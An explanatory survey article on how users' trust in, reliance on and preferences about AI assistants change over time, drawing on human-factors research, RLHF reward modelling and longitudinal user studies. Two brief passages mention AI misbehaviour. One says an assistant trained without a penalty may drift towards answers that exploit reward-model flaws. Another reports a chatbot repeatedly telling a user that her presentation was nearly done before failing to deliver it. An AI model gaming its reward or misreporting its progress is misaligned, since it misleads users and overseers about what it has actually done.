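# How trust in an AI assistant, and what its users want, change with use

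## Trust, reliance, preferences and reward models

An AI assistant is a program, now usually a large language model, that answers questions, gives advice and carries out tasks in conversation. Many people consult the same assistant for months or years, and how they use it can change over that time. They may check its answers less or more than they used to, or hand over work they once did themselves. Some researchers argue that they also come to want different things, both from the assistant and from other people.

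Two fields study parts of this subject. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined for decades when operators trust an autopilot or a plant controller, and when they should. Machine-learning researchers have studied how to train an assistant on people's choices between answers. Engineers who train assistants mostly treat a choice as evidence of a stable preference, but human-factors researchers have long found that people's attitudes to a machine change with experience.

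### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The usual definitions of trust and reliance go back to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behavior, which with an AI assistant means accepting its advice, delegating a task to it or leaving its output unchecked.

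Earlier researchers had used the word "trust" for a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act. Lee and See sorted these uses with a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust a controller and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own ability also affect whether they use it. Relying on automation too much or too little can cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected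 automated controllers that could have helped them.

The same gap between attitude and behaviour appears with AI assistants. The interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who called AI terrible at maths but relied on it anyway, because at two in the morning there was nobody else to ask. In the laboratory study *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), some participants discussed four reasoning questions with an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer, and saw the correct answer after each conversation. They rated the assistant's reliability 2.5 out of 7, but when it again disagreed with them on a fifth question, they followed its advice 61% of the time.

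The fifth question was the one each participant had been least sure of, so following the advice was not necessarily irrational. People with little faith in their own answer may follow an adviser they rate poorly, as Lee and See's point about self-confidence would suggest. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues used questions that participants had answered confidently and correctly, and the figure fell to 21%. Participants earned no money for being right in either experiment, so they had little reason to resist the advice.

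Ratings give some information about behaviour. In an experiment on AI explanations, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation (r = 0.425) between scores on a trust questionnaire and following the AI's advice. The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in who followed the advice, so a researcher who has only the questionnaire knows rather little about reliance. Conversation logs have a different limitation. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), they record what a user typed next but mostly omit what the user privately believed and later decided.

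### Calibration, over-reliance and under-reliance

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds capability and distrust when trust falls short of it. They add two refinements that suit language models, since a model may handle one request well and fail the next. Resolution is how finely trust tracks capability. Someone who trusts an assistant that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. For example, a user might accept an assistant's translations but check its arithmetic.

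To find out whether people accept the right answers in particular, researchers count decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that do this. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Take an invented case in which an assistant makes 100 suggestions:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
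|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong suggestions | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The user accepted 14 of the 20 wrong suggestions, an over-reliance rate of 70%, and rejected 4 of the 80 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 5%. Her overall acceptance rate doesn't show how many errors she let through, because 90% looks only a little too high for an assistant that is right 80% of the time. She handled 82 suggestions correctly (76 accepted, 6 rejected), compared with 80 if she had accepted everything unread.

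Knowing more accurately how reliable the assistant was overall would not have helped her. Someone who knows that one suggestion in five is wrong still doesn't know which one, and if checking takes a lot of effort, she may reasonably accept them all. To keep over-reliance low, users also need some ability to tell good output from bad, or the willingness to check it.

The simple count has a weakness too, because it mixes cases in which the assistant misled the user with cases in which she would have made the same mistake alone. If she had already reached the same wrong answer herself in nine of the 14 bad acceptances, the assistant misled her only five times. To separate the two, 20 of the 22 experiments ask people for their own answer first, then show the advice and let them revise. This design is sound, though few people follow that routine at home. Most of the experiments also score each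 decision separately, and Raees and Papangelis consider how reliance develops over time under-explored.

### Beliefs, preferences and habits

When a person treats an assistant differently after a year of use, at least three things may have changed.

One thing that changes with use is what users believe about the assistant. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for train times, gets the wrong time twice, and from then on checks the timetable. She still wants to arrive on time, but she has learned that the assistant's train times can be wrong.

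A preference change is a change in how a person ranks the same options. For example, a man who used to like long answers with all the reasoning laid out might, after a year, pick the short answer whenever he has both in front of him, even though he thinks they are equally accurate, has as much time to read as before, and has learned nothing new about them.

Using an AI assistant can change people's habits and skills without changing their beliefs or preferences. For example, an office worker who has let the assistant draft her letters for a year now opens it without considering whether she needs it, and she drafts more slowly on her own. She may still think she writes better letters than the assistant does, and still prefer her own.

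These changes are hard to tell apart in data because each could produce the same behavior. A user might accept drafts without editing them because of a mistaken belief about the assistant, a changed preference, or a lost skill. In principle, each responds differently to intervention. Accurate information about the assistant's error rate should correct a mistaken belief but not alter a changed preference, and practice should restore a skill. Choices also vary by chance, so a person who faces the same close choice on two days may answer differently without having changed at all. A shift in someone's choices is therefore weak evidence of a shift in what they want, unless the researcher has held the options and the information constant.

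### How a reward model is made

Companies that train assistants cannot observe preferences directly either, so they infer them from choices. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to score the assistant's responses, then uses those scores to train the assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the standard method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) details an early version, used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT, which came out before ChatGPT.

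Ouyang and colleagues began by hiring 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. The team then trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model could follow instructions reasonably well.

The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example of such a comparison from the public dataset PRISM. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The human judge preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

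A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns such choices into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A to the prompt, and the sigmoid converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten to every score leaves all the probabilities the same, because only differences count. A score therefore has no meaning in isolation, and a bad answer can have a high score because it beat a worse one.

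The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number. To fit it, engineers compute a loss for each recorded choice:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. The procedure still works when judges disagree. If seven judges in ten prefer A to B, the best fit scores A about 0.85 points above B.

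Human judges take no part in the last step. The assistant answers a new set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers also subtract a penalty from the score, which grows as the assistant departs from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the assistant may drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

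Developers have since varied this recipe. Direct preference optimization trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers also use another language model for some of the judging, sometimes with a written rubric, and for tasks such as mathematics they can use a program to check answers and reward the correct ones. Lambert nonetheless finds that AI feedback has not completely replaced human comparisons, and that companies regard their human data as a substantial advantage.

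### Who judges, and when

InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts. Ouyang and colleagues say the model learned the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". According to Lambert, professional workforces still produce much of the comparison data for the most popular models. They work from detailed instructions and deliver the data in weekly batches, with a typical contract lasting perhaps six weeks. Some applications also show ordinary users two answers and ask which is better, or offer a thumbs-up button. Some products use those clicks for training, while others use them only for evaluation.

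A preference label usually records which of two answers a person picked in a single sitting, before anyone had acted on either. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these labels as ground truth, because people make them under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong or a long one that only looks helpful.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate a conversation with an assistant when it ended and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving by email. Over two weeks, the extension captured 182 conversations from eight participants, who rated 71 of them a second time. Trust ratings changed between the two occasions (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, which participants attributed to checking other sources and revisiting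 their options. With eight people, this result is only suggestive. It also looks more like a change in beliefs than in preferences, since the participants had learned more about the answers. Even so, a reward model fitted to the first ratings would not have reflected the change.

A standard reward model would also miss a change of preference, because its score depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the date, the judge or the judge's history with the assistant. Lambert traces this to the origins of reinforcement learning, whose methods assume that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward, whereas human preferences drift. He raises the possibility that labelling many examples in a row changes the labeller's own preferences.

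### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether users' trust in an assistant comes to match its reliability as they gain experience with it. Some think users find out where it fails and adjust their trust, while others think repeated smooth use raises trust whether or not the answers are reliable. The outcome depends largely on how often users learn that an answer was wrong.

Whether use changes what people want is even less settled, because most of the measurements could also reflect beliefs, habits or noise. If wants do change, developers could periodically collect new comparisons and refit the reward model. Critics object that the assistant may have shaped the preferences in the new data, and some have built formal models in which a person's reward function can change and the AI can influence it. Refitting also doesn't answer the moral question of whether an assistant that has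 changed what someone wants should serve her current preferences or her earlier ones, which may be opposite.

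## The view that users learn from experience how far to trust an assistant

On one account, people learn how far to trust an assistant much as they learn how far to trust a weather forecast, by keeping a running estimate of its competence. The estimate rises a little with each answer that turns out right and falls with each one that turns out wrong, and with enough answers it comes to reflect how good the assistant is.

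This account explains a lot with few assumptions. New users may trust an assistant far too much or too little because they have only hearsay and first impressions. Two people who start with very different levels of trust should still move closer together as they watch the same assistant succeed and fail. Users do not need to be good at statistics for this to work, as long as outcomes push their trust in the right direction. If the account is correct, over-reliance is mostly a beginner's problem, and developers can best reduce it by helping people find out which answers were wrong.

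### Operators of a pasteurization plant

Human-factors researchers developed this account for industrial machinery. In 1987 the engineering psychologist Bonnie Muir adapted a theory of how couples come to trust each other. In that theory, a person first learns whether a partner's behaviour is predictable, then concludes that the partner is dependable, and eventually has faith that the partner will behave well in new situations. Muir proposed that trust in a machine goes through the same stages, so an operator who has watched a controller behave consistently for weeks would come to trust it under conditions she has not yet seen.

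When Muir and the psychologist Neville Moray later tested the order of the stages on a simulated plant, they found something closer to the reverse, with faith mattering most at the start and predictability later. This is only a limited problem for the learning account, because someone using an unfamiliar machine has no record to judge it by. Their first trust has to come from elsewhere, such as the reputation of the machine's makers, and experience can only correct it afterwards.

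In 1992, John Lee and Moray ran the best-known early experiment on how that correction happens. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the set-up. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or control by hand. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

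Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray fitted the ratings with an equation in which trust on each trial depends on trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault has occurred. Lee (1992) found in his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that the effects of both temporary and continuous faults were spread over several trials, so one good trial did not restore the trust lost in a bad one.

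Whether an operator used the automatic controls depended on both her trust in them and her confidence in her own manual control. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in the automatic pump at six out of ten. One rates her own control at eight and takes over, while the other rates his at four and leaves the pump on automatic.

Lee tested this idea in his second experiment, and he and Moray published the work on self-confidence in 1994. A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how operators used automatic control. The model also described operators' behaviour in a third experiment with different faults. The percentages overstate how much trust and self-confidence explain by themselves, because part of the fit comes from the bias terms, which corresponded to people's general attitudes towards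 automation. The percentages are still far above the 18% that trust scores alone explained in the experiment on AI explanations.

### Three regularities

Experiments with other machines found a similar pattern, which Yang and her co-workers summarized as three regularities. The first is continuity, which means that a person's trust in a machine depends heavily on their trust in it a moment ago. The second is negativity bias, which means that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. The third is stabilization, which means that an average person's trust settles as they keep working with the same machine.

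Much of the early evidence for negativity bias came from experiments with only one or two failures, which might have had a large effect simply because they were rare. Yang and colleagues therefore tested 75 people with a decision aid that failed more often. It was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 later trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, first on their own and then again after seeing the aid's recommendation. They then learned whether their final answer was correct, which also told them whether the aid had been right, since there were only two options. After each trial, they marked their trust in the aid on a line, and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

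Failures again changed trust more than successes did, but the size of the change also depended on participants' own answers. When the aid was wrong, they lost more trust if their final answer was wrong too, and marginally more if their own first answer about the picture had been right. When the aid was right, they gained more trust if their own first answer had been wrong.

Yang and colleagues class these effects as biases. They illustrate the effect of the final outcome with two patients who have the same symptoms. A clinical decision system wrongly tells both that they don't need a colonoscopy. One insists on having one anyway, and doctors remove the polyps that would have killed him. The other goes without, and soon learns that he has cancer. The system made the same mistake with both patients, but the second has more reason to resent it.

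How badly these effects fit the learning account depends on what trust is an estimate of. If it is an estimate of the aid's accuracy, a correct recommendation should affect trust equally whether or not the person needed it. But Lee and See define trust in terms of whether the machine will help a person reach their goals, and a correct recommendation helps most when the person would otherwise have been wrong. The effect of the final outcome is harder to reconcile with the account, because the aid gave equally bad advice in both cases and the person happened to overrule it in one of them.

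### Trust as a weighted count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, put the three regularities into a simple mathematical model. They describe a person's trust at any moment with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two positive numbers, a and b, fix its shape. One can think of a as the weight of evidence that the machine works and b as the weight of evidence that it doesn't. The model's prediction of the person's trust is the mean of the curve:

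mean trust = a / (a + b)

Each success increases a by ws, and each failure increases b by wf. The weights can differ from each other and between people, as can the starting values of a and b, which represent the person's trust before using the assistant.

Take an invented user who starts with a = b = 2, and for whom ws = 1 and wf = 3:

| Moment | a | b | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
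| After 10 successes | 12 | 2 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| After 1 failure | 12 | 5 | 12/17 = 0.71 |
| After 18 more successes | 30 | 5 | 30/35 = 0.86 |

Each outcome only adds to the existing value of a or b, so earlier experience continues to affect trust. The failure raised a + b from 14 to 17, which reduced trust to 14/17 of its previous level. It takes 18 successes to recover that loss.

In this model, negativity bias arises partly because a failure has three times the weight of a success, and partly because a user who already trusts the assistant a good deal learns little from another success. At a = 12 and b = 2, an eleventh success would have raised trust by about 0.01, while the failure lowered it by 0.15. Even if both weights had been 1, the failure would have lowered trust by 0.057, six times as much as a success would have added.

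Someone who weighted successes and failures equally would therefore also show a steep drop after a long good run, so such a drop doesn't prove that people overweight failures. Better evidence is that Guo and Yang found wf larger than ws for most of the people whose ratings they fitted. Their formula also implies that a success can sometimes move trust more than a failure does. With the same weights and the same total of 14, this happens when trust is below about 0.27.

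Stabilization follows because a and b keep growing, so any single outcome matters less and less. If the user in the example met a second failure after the 18 successes, her trust would fall from 0.86 to 0.79, less than half of the first drop. Over a very long run, with a machine that succeeds a fraction r of the time, trust approaches a fixed level:

long-run trust = r × ws / (r × ws + (1 − r) × wf)

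The claim that experience overrides first impressions means, precisely, that the starting values do not appear in this formula. Suppose an enthusiast's trust starts at 0.9 (a = 9, b = 1) and a sceptic's at 0.1 (a = 1, b = 9), both with the weights above. After 100 exchanges with an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the enthusiast's trust is 0.76 and the sceptic's is 0.70.

Both are heading for 0.75, although the assistant is right 90% of the time. In the formula, long-run trust equals r only if the two weights are the same. If wf is three times ws, a user's trust settles at 0.44 for an assistant that is right 70% of the time, 0.57 for one that is right 80% of the time, and 0.75 for one that is right 90% of the time. Such a user ranks assistants correctly and tells them apart well, so in Lee and See's terms her resolution is good. But as an estimate of accuracy, her trust stays too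 low however long she uses the assistant. It would settle at 0.9 only if the assistant were right about 96% of the time.

Giving bad answers more weight than good ones isn't necessarily a mistake. A trust rating is not a probability, and the weights may be sensible for someone who loses as much from one bad answer as she gains from three good ones. Still, in the model, trust can respond to evidence in an orderly way, and settle, without ever matching the assistant's reliability.

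Guo and Yang tested the model on trust ratings from 39 people who monitored four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones with a joystick while checking their pictures for threats, and could see the display for only one of these tasks at a time. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after each. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang fitted the two starting values and the two weights to some of that person's ratings, using the other 38 people's values to guide what was plausible.

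The predictions had a root mean square error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, clearly better than two earlier models, including Lee and Moray's. Guo and Yang classified the participants as Bayesian decision makers, oscillators or disbelievers. The last two types suggest that steady learning from outcomes doesn't describe everyone equally well.

### What the user has to see

Guo and Yang assume that the person observes whether the machine succeeded at each task. This is easy to arrange in the laboratory but harder to count on in ordinary life. In their own example, a household robot reminds an elderly man of a medical appointment. He goes to the doctor's office without checking the calendar and discovers there that the doctor has moved the appointment and the robot had failed to update its records. He can lower his trust only because he found out about the mistake. If the robot had given him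 a wrong fact about history, he might never have learned that it was wrong.

People who ask an AI assistant for a summary or an explanation often cannot tell how good the answer is. The model of trust has no rule for this case, and some researchers hold that trust rises anyway when nothing visibly goes wrong. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust, so they gathered the least evidence about the controllers they trusted most.

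Two other simplifications matter for AI assistants in particular. Guo and Yang treat the machine's reliability as constant, and their model gives old and recent outcomes the same weight. But companies often replace the AI model behind an assistant. Suppose the user in the example has had 1,000 exchanges with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, and an update then makes it right only half the time. After 100 exchanges with the worse version, her trust would still be 0.68. For a new user who started at 0.5 and saw only those 100 exchanges, it would be 0.25. If real users adjust faster than that, they must be giving more weight to recent outcomes than Guo and Yang's model does.

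The model also has only one count for the whole machine. This works for a pump, which has one job. But if an assistant is good at rewording letters and poor at finding legal precedents, the user needs a separate count for each task. With a single count, the user will trust it too little with the letters and too much with the precedents.

### Evidence from people who use AI assistants

Laboratory evidence with language models agrees with this view on at least one point. When Jones and colleagues showed participants four wrong answers in a row, each with the correction, the participants rated the assistant's reliability low. There is also some evidence that people learn from working with AI more generally. Earlier research had suggested that a person and an AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human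 learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, a reanalysis led by its researchers suggests that this finding was too pessimistic. But a team can improve for several reasons, and people who get better at the task itself have not necessarily got better at knowing when to trust the AI.

Researchers have to question users repeatedly over months to see whether trust follows experience in daily life. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% in the first wave to 96% in the third. The average rating of AI's reliability went from 4.1 to 5.0 and then 4.9 on an eight-point scale, while the rating of how safely AI handles data fell from 5.9 to 5.5 and then 4.9.

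Hümmer and colleagues read this as trust becoming more differentiated. Respondents came to think better of AI as a problem-solver without becoming uncritical, and grew warier about their data. That fits the idea that people learn particular things about an assistant instead of just trusting it more in general. But learning from experience explains only the better opinion of AI as a problem-solver. Users can find out that a calculation was wrong, but they rarely see what a company does with their data, so the growing caution about data probably came from another source, such as news or workplace rules.

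The samples were also very small, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents in the three waves. They were recruited by convenience, and some people dropped out while others joined. Students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the third. Hümmer and colleagues call the work a pilot and ran no significance tests. A rough check can use the means and standard deviations, treating the first and third waves as separate random samples. The rise in the reliability rating is then about two standard errors, which is borderline, and the fall in the data-safety rating is about 1.7, which could easily be chance.

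Another result from the same respondents, nearly all of whom used AI every day, casts some doubt on the idea that experience had taught them when to trust it. Each wave included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimization problem with constraints. Respondents who used ChatGPT for a problem said whether they thought the solution was correct. On the hardest problem, only 47.8% of answers were correct, and the share of respondents who believed their solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share whose solution was correct.

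In a much larger study, summarised by the podcast network WRKdefined, participants instead became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The study surveyed more than 1,000 people in the US in six waves over ten months. The decline was pronounced for personal activities that mattered to people, while delegation of professional writing stayed fairly stable. People who trusted AI more, saw it as more humanlike or had a more positive attitude towards it were consistently more willing to delegate and disclose. WRKdefined interprets the pattern as calibration, but its summary gives no figures for the size of the decline and does not name the researchers.

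The study is very probably one by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a psychological research institute in Tübingen, because the number of waves, the period and the sample all match. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* describes a project to follow how trust, self-efficacy and willingness to engage with AI develop together. Henestrosa (2025), in the draft *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, reports that the researchers questioned Americans, most of whom already used AI, every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. The first wave had 1,007 respondents and the last 514.

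The panel's measures are self-reports. In one that Luther and Kimmerle describe in *Handing over the Pen?*, respondents chose on a four-point scale how much AI assistance they would want for eight private and professional writing tasks. In the first wave, those who found AI more trustworthy were more willing to delegate, as the learning account would predict. But seeing AI as intelligent made no significant difference, which is odd if trust matters because it is an estimate of competence.

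Comparing different people cannot show what happens when one person's trust changes. In *From Creepiness to Delegation*, Ehrhardt sets out a better test using the same panel. He compares each respondent with their own average across the waves, and asks whether a change in how useful or creepy they find their favourite AI precedes a change in trust, and whether a change in trust precedes a change in willingness to delegate. He also tests whether losses have a larger effect than gains, which would be negativity bias over months. He counts 434 respondents in the sixth wave, fewer than Henestrosa does, perhaps because he used stricter inclusion criteria.

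If willingness to delegate did fall, a natural explanation is that people began with inflated hopes, tried the assistants on real tasks, and learned where they failed. This is uncertain, partly because about half the respondents had left by the last wave, and those who stayed may differ from those who left. The measures that Ehrhardt and Luther and Kimmerle describe also do not include how often the AI was right for each person, so we cannot tell whether people's lower willingness better matched the AI's reliability. AI models also improved considerably over those ten months, which by itself should have made people more willing to delegate if they were tracking competence.

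The split between personal and professional tasks has another possible explanation. Users may have noticed that an assistant writes a worse letter to a friend than to a client, because it knows less about the friend. But they may equally have decided that they want to write to friends themselves, however well an assistant could do it, in which case their estimate of its competence hasn't changed.

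Ehrhardt's doctoral research gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. IWM's *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026) reports that he found across several studies that people often regard AI as less trustworthy and riskier than human experts, yet prefer it in certain situations. Whether they adopt its suggestions depends partly on how useful or how creepy they find it. People who trust and accept an AI do not automatically delegate to it, because delegating also requires a general willingness to hand responsibility to a technical system. A user's successes and failures with an assistant may therefore teach her how good it is without determining how much she wants it to do for her.

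## The view that repeated use raises trust without better grounds for it

Users can learn from experience how far to trust an assistant only if they find out when it was wrong. According to a rival view, they often don't find out, and their trust rises anyway. It can rise because the assistant becomes familiar, takes little effort to use, and helps them a good deal in the first weeks, even if it has not improved and they have not checked its answers.

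People can come to trust an assistant too much without being careless. Suppose an assistant gives a woman 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and she discovers five of the mistakes. As far as she knows, it was right 95 times, so she is likely to trust it too much even if she weighs that record carefully. The record also gives her a reason to check less, and if she does, she will discover even fewer of the next 20 mistakes.

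In experiments by Jones and colleagues, when participants did not see the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Undiscovered mistakes therefore did little or nothing to make the assistant less persuasive. But the rival view is that trust rises, which is a stronger claim, and testing it requires measuring the same people repeatedly.

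### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, took such measurements in a trial at Google DeepMind. For five days in a row, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. Each day had its own topic, such as setting boundaries. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

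The team mainly wanted to test personalization, so it randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot. The plain version kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory version received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations. The survey version received a profile that another AI model had written from the participant's answers to a long questionnaire, which all participants had filled in beforehand.

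After each session, participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot. They also rated its competence on an 11-step scale and said, on a seven-point scale, whether they would act on that day's advice. With the plain version, closeness rose by 0.15 of a point per session, competence by 0.14 and willingness to act on the advice by 0.08, for total rises of about 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 from the first session to the fifth. The trends were much the same with the other two versions, except that willingness to act on advice rose somewhat faster with the survey version. Ratings of the chatbot's usefulness also rose, but ratings of how appropriately it behaved stayed flat.

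The results for the plain version are the best evidence for the view. That chatbot kept no information about its users from one day to the next, yet people rated it more competent as the week went on. Their appropriateness ratings stayed flat, which suggests that they weren't just becoming more generous in all their ratings.

Other explanations are possible, though. Every participant used a chatbot, so there is no comparison with people who answered the same questions for five days without one. Random assignment supports conclusions about differences between the three versions, but not about a trend they share. Participants may have learned to ask better questions and so got better advice. The later topics may have suited the chatbot better, and the people who liked it least may have been among the 108 who dropped out. The team also didn't measure whether the advice was good. If participants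 began the week too sceptical, coming to see the chatbot as more competent could have made their view of it more accurate.

A longer study is similarly ambiguous. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), participants discussed possible misinformation with an AI over a month. Their rate of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in the fourth week, while a measure of their independent thinking did not detectably change. But the AI improved their performance while they were using it, so they may have had good reason to agree with it more.

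Personalization made less difference in the DeepMind trial than one might expect. On the first day it made people less willing to act on the advice, by 0.34 points with the memory version and 0.39 with the survey version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built any rapport. That can't explain the result for the memory version, which had no earlier conversations to draw on yet. The researchers also point out that the personalized versions had different instructions from the plain one, which may have affected the advice. By the fifth day, the survey version's deficit had shrunk by about half.

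After the last session, the team tested over-reliance. Participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip, believing that they would earn money for each physically possible use and a bonus if all 20 were possible. An assistant suggested 20 uses, ten of which the team considered impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. People who had used a personalized version accepted about as many of the impossible suggestions as the others did. The differences were less than a fifth of a suggestion and could easily be due to chance. The team ran the test only once, so it can't show whether five days of use had made anyone more accepting. Some of the "impossible" uses are also debatable. For example, a magnetized paperclip can replace a compass needle.

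Over the week, participants also became more comfortable with the idea of people seeking advice from AI (up 0.17 points), getting emotional support from it (0.45), being friends with it (0.47) and telling it intimate things (0.74). Approval of seeking advice ended lower with the two personalized versions than with the plain one.

People who had used the plain or memory version also reported being less comfortable than before with asking acquaintances, friends and experts for personal advice. With the survey version, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. It was 0.30 points higher for experts than with the plain version, and 0.25 points higher for friends, though the difference for friends fell just short of statistical significance. These differences, unlike the decline, are between randomly assigned groups. Akbulut and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot working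 from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to substitute it for a human adviser.

By the end of the trial, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking any of the humans. However, the question about chatbots had changed. Before the trial it gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, and afterwards it was about the chatbot participants had just used for five days.

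### Early benefits and later failures

An assistant has little time to let someone down badly in five days. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked people about longer experience in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. Between April and July 2025, the researchers, several of them at Google, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of whom used chatbots daily. Participants recorded videos about recent experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices. The researchers later interviewed 12 of them again.

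Participants most often reported that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives, which Beacock and colleagues call a gain in perceived agency. One man had fixed a door with a chatbot's help. Another had learned enough about autism services to judge whether his son's clinicians were competent. Such gains often produced a surge of early enthusiasm, and later errors, even serious ones, did little to reduce people's use.

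Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to deliver. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her recognize spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

Beacock and colleagues argue that these cases challenge Muir's stage model, in which trust builds gradually as a machine performs well and declines when it fails. In their account, users pay more attention to how capable they feel with the AI than to how reliable it is. A medical student named Sal laughed off an invented figure in some investment advice, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

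Sal's remark is an example of reliance without trust, which Lee and See's distinction between the two allows for. Rhonda's case is harder to classify. If trust is the attitude that an assistant will help her reach her goals, she trusts it, and she has a reason to, because one ruined evening matters little compared with help in leaving a cult. The strength of that reason depends on whether the chatbot helped as much as she thinks it did. Interviews can't establish that, and Beacock and colleagues accept that some perceived gains may be illusory.

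The researchers looked for active daily users, so they would have missed anyone who gave up on chatbots after a bad mistake. The interviews show that some people carry on after serious failures, but not how common this is.

Those most exposed may include people with unpredictable lives and little money or support, who tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and to report the largest gains. Angela, who had several jobs and had recently lost a parent, described her chatbot as her trainer, nutritionist, adviser and big sister. People in her position may also have the fewest others to check its advice with. Participants who doubted their own judgement often deferred to the AI and sometimes blamed themselves when it did badly.

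### Beliefs that stay where they are

Rhonda knew that the chatbot had failed. An experiment can measure more systematically how often people keep the same opinion of an AI after seeing how it performed. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) analysed data from 240 people who each completed ten trials on grammar, ten on travel planning and ten on questions about images. In every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

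The data come from an earlier paper, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which reports that people carried their beliefs about the AI from one task into the next. This is partly reasonable, since skill at one task can indicate skill at another. But an AI's success with grammar can also raise people's trust in travel plans that nobody has checked.

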